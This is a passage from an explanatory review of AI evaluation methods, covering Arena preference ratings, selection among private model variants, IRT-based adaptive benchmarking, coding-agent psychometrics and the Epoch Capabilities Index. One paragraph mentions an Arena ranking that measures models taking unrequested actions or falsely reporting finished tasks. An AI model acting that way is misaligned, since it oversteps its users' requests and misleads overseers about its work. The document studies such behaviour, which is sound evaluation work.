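| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

These figures come from observed votes, not an experiment. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute to length some of the credit the model deserves. The corrected ranking probably reflects substance more closely, but it doesn't measure correctness. LMArena's published rating code, *Arena-Rank*, supports both the plain rating model and the style-controlled one.

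### Ratings that change with the prompt

An overall rating can hide which model is best for a particular job. Queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts. Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get that many.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict the ranking. It takes a prompt and produces a Bradley–Terry coefficient for each of 130 models, so θ becomes a function of the prompt. On 41,507 votes held back for testing, the best version improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as the ordinary leaderboard improved on a coin toss. Much of what can be predicted about a vote therefore depends on the prompt, which a single rating doesn't take into account.

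The researchers also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating for that prompt. In a trial on Arena in January 2025, the router took first place, 25 points above the previous leader, Gemini-exp-1206, although none of the underlying models had improved.

### Selection among private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option, drawing on about 2 million votes and covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. To find private models, they scraped 5,800 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them, an imperfect method because models sometimes answer wrongly. They counted 27 variants from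 Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. A developer could release the variant with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

This inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such variants and measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant will be rated about 15 points too high on average. With 27 variants, the average excess is 20 points. In the ranking of September 2026, 15 points would have lifted a model from tenth place to about first.

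The effect is smaller on a fixed benchmark because related variants tend to get the same questions right. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. This reduction should be slight on Arena, since each variant is judged on different prompts by different voters.

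Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten variants, and about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With the usual share of ties, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 50 scores is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points.

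The two sides were partly describing different things. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of ten should score about 34 points above the average variant. Only about 7 of those points would be luck and disappear with new votes. The rest would remain, because Arena's users really do prefer that variant. Arena considers such a gain legitimate, on the grounds that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer who can afford to test more variants will get a higher score from equally good research, and the extra points reflect what Arena's users like, which may not make the model better at anything else.

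Cohere's researchers also ran a small live test, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the error ranges overlapped, but a reader who looks only at ranks would still be misled. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this didn't answer the complaint, since choosing which model to release is how the cherry-picking happens. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allow several private variants per provider and keep the results of unreleased ones private. Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough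 new votes arrive. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but a provider that tests more variants still has more chances to find a strong one.

### Unequal sampling and training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience and reweights the votes to keep the ratings unbiased. Extra battles make a model's rating more precise but don't necessarily raise it.

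They also give the developer more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, by the researchers' estimate, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. (Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones gives almost 39%, so little disagreement remains.)

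The researchers tested how much Arena data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of it and comparing them with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score did not improve. Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself, because an AI judge, not people, decides the winner on ArenaHard. That objection is fair about the size of the gain, but training on past prompts very likely helps on the live site too, because ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena rankings and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came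 up again word for word in January 2025.

### How a handful of votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes need to be deleted to change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

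Both deleted votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. As in an Elo update, a vote affects the ratings more when its result is less expected, so a loss to a much weaker opponent counts nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal.

Basketball ratings were also fragile, since deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the difference, though MT-bench also had only six models, which leaves fewer close contests.

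The two deleted votes were the worst possible choice, and deleting two at random would almost never have this effect. The finding shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, not that the ratings were far off, because deleting two votes out of tens of thousands barely moves them. Yang and Chen found the same weakness in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. There, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically significant, even before any allowance for private variants. A change of leader is therefore poor evidence of progress, and a trend in ratings is more informative.

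### What a rising Arena rating shows

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points. Chen and colleagues calculated that a model drawn from the later battles would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the earlier ones. Such a comparison holds only if people judged the same way throughout.

The researchers tested whether people's comparative judgments stayed stable over time, using 1.26 million votes between models that had not changed, such as dated versions and models with fixed public weights. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Comparative judgments were therefore stable over that period, which supports using the ratings to compare older and newer models. The evidence for 2023 is weaker because there were far fewer votes and the stronger model's share fell by several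 percentage points.

The share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, while the share in Russian rose from 1% to about 16%. A new model that is good at Russian gains from this shift, but a retired one can't, because its rating rests on earlier prompts. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had all but stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of prompt, retiring one model before the mix of prompts shifted changed the final ranking. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but this doesn't supply the missing comparisons, which Arena could get by bringing back a few old models at intervals.

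An Arena trend therefore shows that people on the site increasingly prefer newer models' answers to older models' answers. Better ability is surely a large part of the reason, but longer answers, training on Arena's prompts and selection among variants can all make the trend steeper. The trend could also flatten once voters can no longer tell which of two expert-level answers is correct. Their votes will then depend on style or chance, and the ratings will bunch together even if one model is much more capable. The top ten models' ratings were close together in September 2026, which fits this explanation but would also happen if the models were equally good.

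### Why a preference rating cannot reveal a dangerous capability

Suppose two models succeed at cyberattacks 1% and 3% of the time, and two others succeed 90% and 96.5% of the time. In both pairs, when exactly one model succeeds, it is the better one about 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to those contests gives each pair the same gap, about 194 points, although only the second pair is a serious threat. If all models became more dangerous together, the gaps between them might not change.

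Arena's voters are also poorly placed to notice whether a model is capable of serious harm. Few of them ask for help with an attack, fewer could check whether it would work, and a model that refuses may lose the vote regardless of what it can do. In 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking that measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. This ranking covers behavior in ordinary use, so a model could do well on it and still be capable of serious harm.

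The votes that both answers are bad seem to offer a fixed point, because they judge the answers against a standard and not against each other. Frick and colleagues used them in a version of their model that includes an imaginary "bad" competitor with a coefficient of zero:

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Unfortunately, people's standard for rejecting both answers changes over time. Chen and colleagues found fourteen pairs of unchanged models that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Under the formula above, each model would appear to have lost about 88 points. The rise also occurred among repeat voters and after adjustments for the prompts' content, so people had probably become harder to please as AI improved.

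Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by measuring it on some unchanged models and subtracting it from the results of others. This cut the average rise in rejections for the models they tested from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Evaluators could use the same correction to keep an absolute scale steady, but the scale's zero would still be the level Arena's users find acceptable, which has no known relation to the skill needed for a cyberattack.

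## Question and task difficulty in Fluid Benchmarking and coding-agent tests

Arena's ratings have no term for prompt difficulty. Question-level item response theory (IRT) instead estimates a difficulty for every question or task, based on which agents solved it. An evaluator who knows these difficulties can give each agent different questions and still place all the agents on one scale.

John Lalor and colleagues brought the method to language processing in 2016, when they rated systems by IRT ability instead of accuracy. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) applied it to machine-learning classifiers, treating each data point as a question. Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) used it to analyse leaderboards and to find questions that may be unsolvable. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, used IRT to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from about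 100 questions, which were the same for weak and strong models.

### How informative a question is

In the two-parameter model, the information that a question gives about an agent of ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P (1 − P)

where a is the question's slope and P is the agent's chance of solving it. Information is greatest when ability equals difficulty. The table compares a well-matched question with one that is four units too easy.

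| Question | Chance of success (slope 1) | Information (slope 1) | Information (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty equals ability | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty 4 units below ability | 98% | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The easy question gives almost no information about the agent's ability because agents well above and well below this level would solve it too. A steeper slope helps only when the question is near the agent's level. The standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information, so with slopes of 1, about 1,400 of the easy questions give the same precision as 100 well-matched ones.

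### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this formula to choose questions for each model separately, as computerised exams do for people. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a difficulty and a slope for every question, using the results of 102 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These numbers then stay fixed.
2. Ask the new model a question and estimate its ability from its answers so far, combined with a prior.
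3. Calculate the information of every unused question at that ability, and ask the one with the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

In Fluid Benchmarking, every model gets the same first question. Each later question is harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. Weak and strong models both end up with questions they solve about half the time, so their raw averages don't show which is better. Comparing them requires accounting for the difficulty of the questions each one received.

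"Fluid Benchmarking" tests its method on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 snapshots from each model's training. It measures validity, variance and saturation on up to six benchmarks. For validity, it compares a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. For variance, it adds up the jumps in score between successive snapshots and divides by the overall change. For saturation, it calculates how closely the scores follow the order of training, assuming that later snapshots are better.

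| Measure | Number of questions | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Chosen questions, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance (lower is better) | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training order (higher is better) | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

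The middle column of results shows that the ability scale accounts for most of the improvement in validity, and the choice of questions accounts for most of the reduction in variance. With 500 random questions, the ability scale alone made the training curves slightly noisier. Lovish Madaan and colleagues had criticised IRT methods for this in 2024. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem in tinyBenchmarks, which had a variance of 30.5, against 19.8 for plain accuracy on 100 random questions.

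Fluid Benchmarking with 50 questions also beat accuracy on the full benchmarks, but only narrowly on rank error (8.8 against 9.1) and correlation (0.86 against 0.85). The variance of 23.8 reported for full-benchmark accuracy looks odd, since it is more than twice the figure for 500 random questions. The variance measure divides by the overall change, so a few runs that ended near where they started may dominate the average.

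The method also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising. The method works only while the benchmark has questions of suitable difficulty. Questions that none of the 102 models solved all get roughly the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't distinguish well among agents that only those questions would challenge. Evaluators of the most capable agents would have to refit the difficulties regularly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests, where this limit would matter too.

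Another experiment shows that combining different skills on one scale can be misleading. When the researchers fitted one scale to all six benchmarks, a model called Amber appeared to improve on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, during training, even though its accuracy on that test fell. It appeared to improve because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. A dangerous skill that develops out of step with general ability could be hidden in the same way, which is a reason to fit it separately.

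### Separating the model from its scaffold

Testing fewer tasks saves much more money with coding agents, which may work through dozens of steps on each one. An average run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, costs $350 to $500. Because results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave each its own ability:

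P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

They fitted this to public results from SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and GSO (making software run faster). Few agents appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many models and scaffolds do, and these shared parts link the benchmarks.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a fitted ability of 2.61, and the average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.91. With the scaffold Terminus 2, rated −0.49, the model's predicted chance of solving a task of that difficulty is 31%. With ForgeCode, rated 0.77, it is 62%. The two scaffolds' ratings differ by 1.26 units, more than the 0.73 units between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6. Anyone who estimates a trend without accounting for scaffolds could therefore mistake gains from a better scaffold for gains from a better model.

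But the scaffold ratings are often unreliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, and those used once with a strong model tend to get high ratings. The evidence that model and scaffold abilities add together is also weak, because using the larger of the two instead of their sum predicted hidden results on SWE-bench Verified almost as well. Ge and colleagues caution that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with particular scaffolds.

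To test their predictions, they hid some results and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Some tests used unseen combinations of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared in the data, but not together. For unseen tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and another AI agent rated each task on 15 features, such as the complexity of the fix, and a regression estimated the task's difficulty from these ratings.

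| What was hidden | Benchmark | Simple baseline | IRT prediction | Model fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Combinations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
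| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The method did very well on new combinations of familiar parts and much less well on new benchmarks. Its predictions also gave adaptive testing a more accurate starting point. Before a new agent had attempted any task, the average error in its predicted ability was 0.79 units, which random testing took about ten tasks to reach. The advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks.

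*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added summaries of how earlier agents had worked on each task. It estimated agents' full scores on four versions of SWE-bench from a tenth of the tasks, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to screen agents, but the error could hide a modest improvement between releases. Two of the four benchmarks had results from only 14 agents, so each round of testing on those two covered three or four agents.

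### Predicting difficulty before any agent has tried a task

If evaluators could judge a task's difficulty from its description, they could build a test for skills that no agent yet has. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) studied this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and results from 497 agents. They first fitted a Rasch model to the results, which gave an AUC of 0.937. This measures how well the model fits results it has already seen, not how well it predicts new ones. For comparison, Ge and colleagues found that a standard IRT model had an AUC of 0.920 on GSO when fitted to all the results, but 0.814 on results held out from fitting.

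AUC can also be high when the difficulties are useless. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still got 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, although these averages can't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. This criticism only partly applies to the results of Ge and colleagues, because their baseline for unseen tasks already used each agent's success rate. The rise from 0.718 to 0.840 on SWE-bench Verified therefore reflects information about the tasks.

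A stricter measure is the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor used descriptions of the task, a language model's reasoning about it, and how uncertain other models were given that reasoning. The correlation was 0.399 when the predictor had data on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. Ge and colleagues got better predictions when they also supplied the tests and a reference solution, which exist only once someone has solved the task. So descriptions alone can't yet replace trials with real agents, and a forecast for a new kind of dangerous task would be especially uncertain.

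Krsteski and Meyer warn that fitted difficulties can reflect anything that makes agents fail or succeed, including impossible tasks, strict grading, familiarity and noise. An OpenAI audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. One of the audited tasks left out necessary information, so a better programmer might be no more likely to pass it. It had a success rate of 9%, and its fitted difficulty was in the top tenth of the benchmark.

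Krsteski and Meyer suggest comparing predicted with fitted difficulty to find tasks that are flawed or that models have seen in training. In their two examples, a flawed task was much harder than predicted, and a task that models had probably seen in training was easier. The idea is sensible, but these examples barely test it because the predictor gave both tasks the same, almost average difficulty.

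### Gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty

A test can measure an agent precisely only if it has tasks near the agent's level. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted question difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to run from 0, its easiest question, to 1, its hardest. Eight of them had a gap, a continuous stretch with no questions, that covered at least a tenth of the range. The five largest gaps in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, together covered half the range. More questions don't guarantee better coverage. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, had a gap covering 16.5% of the range.

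The researchers argue that an agent could improve substantially within such a gap without its score changing, and that a different mix of difficulties could reverse the order of two agents. Neither can happen under the Rasch model they used to measure difficulty. In that model, a more able agent does better on every question, so changing the mix can change the size of its lead but not which agent is ahead. Gaps would also reduce precision only slightly. If the AIME difficulties spanned ten units, the largest gap would be 1.8 units wide, and the nearest questions would still provide 82% of the maximum information about an agent in the middle of it.

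The concern applies to real agents because their skills are more uneven than the model assumes, as the Codeforces results by topic showed. If an agent improves at only one kind of task, a benchmark without such tasks won't measure the improvement. Sun and colleagues partly filled the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three new questions per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

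### Few models, and many relatives

The accuracy of difficulty estimates depends on the set of agents used to make them. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for the non-agent benchmarks. Even if all 12 had an ability that exactly matched a question's difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty would be 0.58 units under the Rasch model, compared with 0.20 for 102 models. They ran each model up to 32 times per question, which gives a more precise success rate for that model. But Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated runs of one model don't add test-takers. If a model has a peculiar weakness on a question, all its runs will share it. Sun and colleagues found that their difficulty estimates were stable when they left out one model at a time, but this doesn't show that 12 different models would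 have given the same values.

Related models create a similar problem. Ten variants of one model count as ten independent observations in the calculation, although they may fail the same questions for the same reason. Hofmann and colleagues therefore excluded fine-tuned and merged models.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the opposite approach and used every available result, from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They sorted the questions into ten groups by fitted difficulty, then tested newer Qwen3 models that were not included in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the broad order of difficulty held for the newer models. The fitted difficulties were only weakly related to human measures, such as school grade or expert ratings. At least on tests like these, difficulties fitted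 from models may therefore predict how the next model performs better than human judgment does.

### Questions that are not independent

IRT assumes that once ability is known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists common violations: paraphrased questions, questions about the same passage, and questions that can be solved with the same narrow trick. Coding tasks from the same software project may have this problem too. If 100 matched questions are really 20 questions in five versions each, the true standard error is about 0.45, not 0.2, and an apparent difference between two agents may be noise.

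A standard check, Yen's Q3, subtracts the predicted result from each actual result and finds pairs of questions for which these differences correlate across agents. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends this check but does not use it in its own experiments.

### Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks

Wrong answer keys distort ability estimates most for the best agents. Suppose five of 100 equally difficult questions have wrong keys, so correct answers to those five are always marked wrong. An agent that should score 50% then gets 47.5%, which lowers its estimated ability by 0.1 units, while an agent that should score 98% gets 93%, which lowers its estimate by 1.3. As a result, the best agents look closer to the rest than they are, and steady progress appears to slow down.

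Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys with a model that adds a floor c and a ceiling d to each question:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The method compares two fits for each question, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0. If the second fits better, more able models are less likely to match the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. The test covered 114 models and about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, weighing the judgments of other strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. This check is partly circular, because the method flags questions on which strong models disagree with the key.

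Fluid Benchmarking avoids many mislabelled questions without a separate check for them, because it selects informative questions, and a wrong answer key usually gives a question a shallow slope and therefore little information. Its selections of 100 questions from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random selections.

Removing every question that looks odd would be risky, however. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a question may correlate weakly with the total score because it draws on a different ability rather than because it is faulty. A cyberattack task that only a specialised agent solves could show the same weak correlation. Duan and colleagues also use a ceiling to separate impossible tasks from hard ones, but this requires agents strong enough to show where success levels off. If no agent has solved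 a task, one can't tell from the results whether it is impossible or the next model will solve it.

### Questions that leaked into training

An agent may also have seen the questions, or their answers, during training. Suppose an agent takes 100 questions exactly at its level and has memorised 20 of them. It solves those 20 and half of the rest, so it scores 60% and its estimated ability is 0.41 units too high. Newer agents are more likely to have seen an old benchmark, so leaks tend to make progress look faster than it is. Refitting the difficulties doesn't solve this, because it still gives each question the same difficulty for agents that saw it and agents that didn't.

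Wrong keys can help expose the problem, since an agent that agrees with them unusually often may have learned from the benchmark or similar data. Land and Bikel examined six reward models, which score other models' answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the benchmark had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to such tests. In either case, its rating would overstate its ability on new questions.

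## How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks on one scale

Estimating the difficulty of every question requires knowing which questions each model got right, but developers often publish only a total score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses only total scores. It treats each benchmark as a single question and a model's score on it as the chance of answering correctly. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, from old tests of common sense to research mathematics.

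Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part.

### One ability per model, a difficulty and a slope per benchmark

The formula is the two-parameter model with new letters:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which Epoch calls capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch sets the scale's zero point and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) a rating of 130 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) a rating of 150.

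The slope depends on how similar in difficulty a benchmark's tasks are. Scores rise quickly once models reach the required level if the tasks are all about equally hard, but slowly if they range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
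|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. A model scores 20% when it is 1.39/α points below the benchmark's difficulty and 80% when it is the same distance above it, so the gap is 2.77/α. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near 145, but it saturates sooner. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, and at that pace they would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

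### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on seven benchmarks, so four-fifths of the response table was blank. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

Their program started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted these numbers to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit equals roughly 24 of today's ECI points.

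Least squares treats a miss of two percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, however, going from 97% to 99% takes about fourteen times as much ability as going from 50% to 52%. Epoch's current fit allows for this by assuming that scores scatter around their predicted value μ in a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

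Each benchmark has its own σ, so a noisy benchmark has less influence. If σ is 10 percentage points, Epoch expects scores to scatter by 10 points around a prediction of 50%, but by only 2.8 points around a prediction of 98%.

The current fit is also Bayesian, and Epoch publishes each model's mean estimate with a 90% interval. The priors on ability and difficulty are flat, so they don't pull the newest models back towards the average. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so that no rating rests only on very high or very low scores.

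These are some of the ratings that Epoch AI used in an analysis of September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
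| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch defines their values, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. An error in the size of a point therefore shifts scores more the farther they are from those two values. This is partly why Claude Fable 5's interval is almost three times as wide as GPT-5.1's. The index is least precise for very weak models and the strongest ones. Claude Fable 5's lead meant little, because three other models released between April and July 2026 were within 1.5 points of it.

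Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old ratings move a little. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose newest model dates from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1.

### How well the index predicts other results

Ho and colleagues compared their ratings with METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of software tasks. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every model.

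They repeated this with single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Six single benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, but each covered at most 13 models.

This comparison doesn't show that the rating model is useful, because any method of combining several tests averages out the noise in each. The natural baseline is a plain average of benchmark scores, adjusted for which benchmarks each model took, but Ho and colleagues did not test one. Release date would be another baseline. Newer models tend to have both higher abilities and longer time horizons, so a rating that merely rose steadily with time could also have had a high R².

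On the fitted line, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 of today's points. This is close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives for when the index launched.

The formula also reproduces most of the scores that went into the fit. The average R² was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. There were two clear exceptions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.
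- On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on code and Google on images. They cite Greg Burnham of Epoch, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that a second factor besides general ability explained much of the remaining variation. This factor, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

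SWE-bench Verified also predicted time horizons poorly, even though METR's tasks involve software too. Its R² was negative, which means that guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, most scores were near the bottom. These scores were easy to predict, so the index's fit there is little evidence that it can track cyber skill.

In another check, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions did about equally well in cross-validation, with an R² of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for the line. But under the curve, going from 85% to 95% takes three times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while under the line both take the same increase.

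Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, both rises multiply the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But treating the two rises as equal progress is a convention, and these data give no reason to prefer it to the alternative.

### The trend since 2023 and the break in 2024

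To measure the trend, Ho and colleagues used only models that set a record when they came out. Since 2023, these models had improved by an average of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on today's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. The average rate didn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When they refitted the statistical model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

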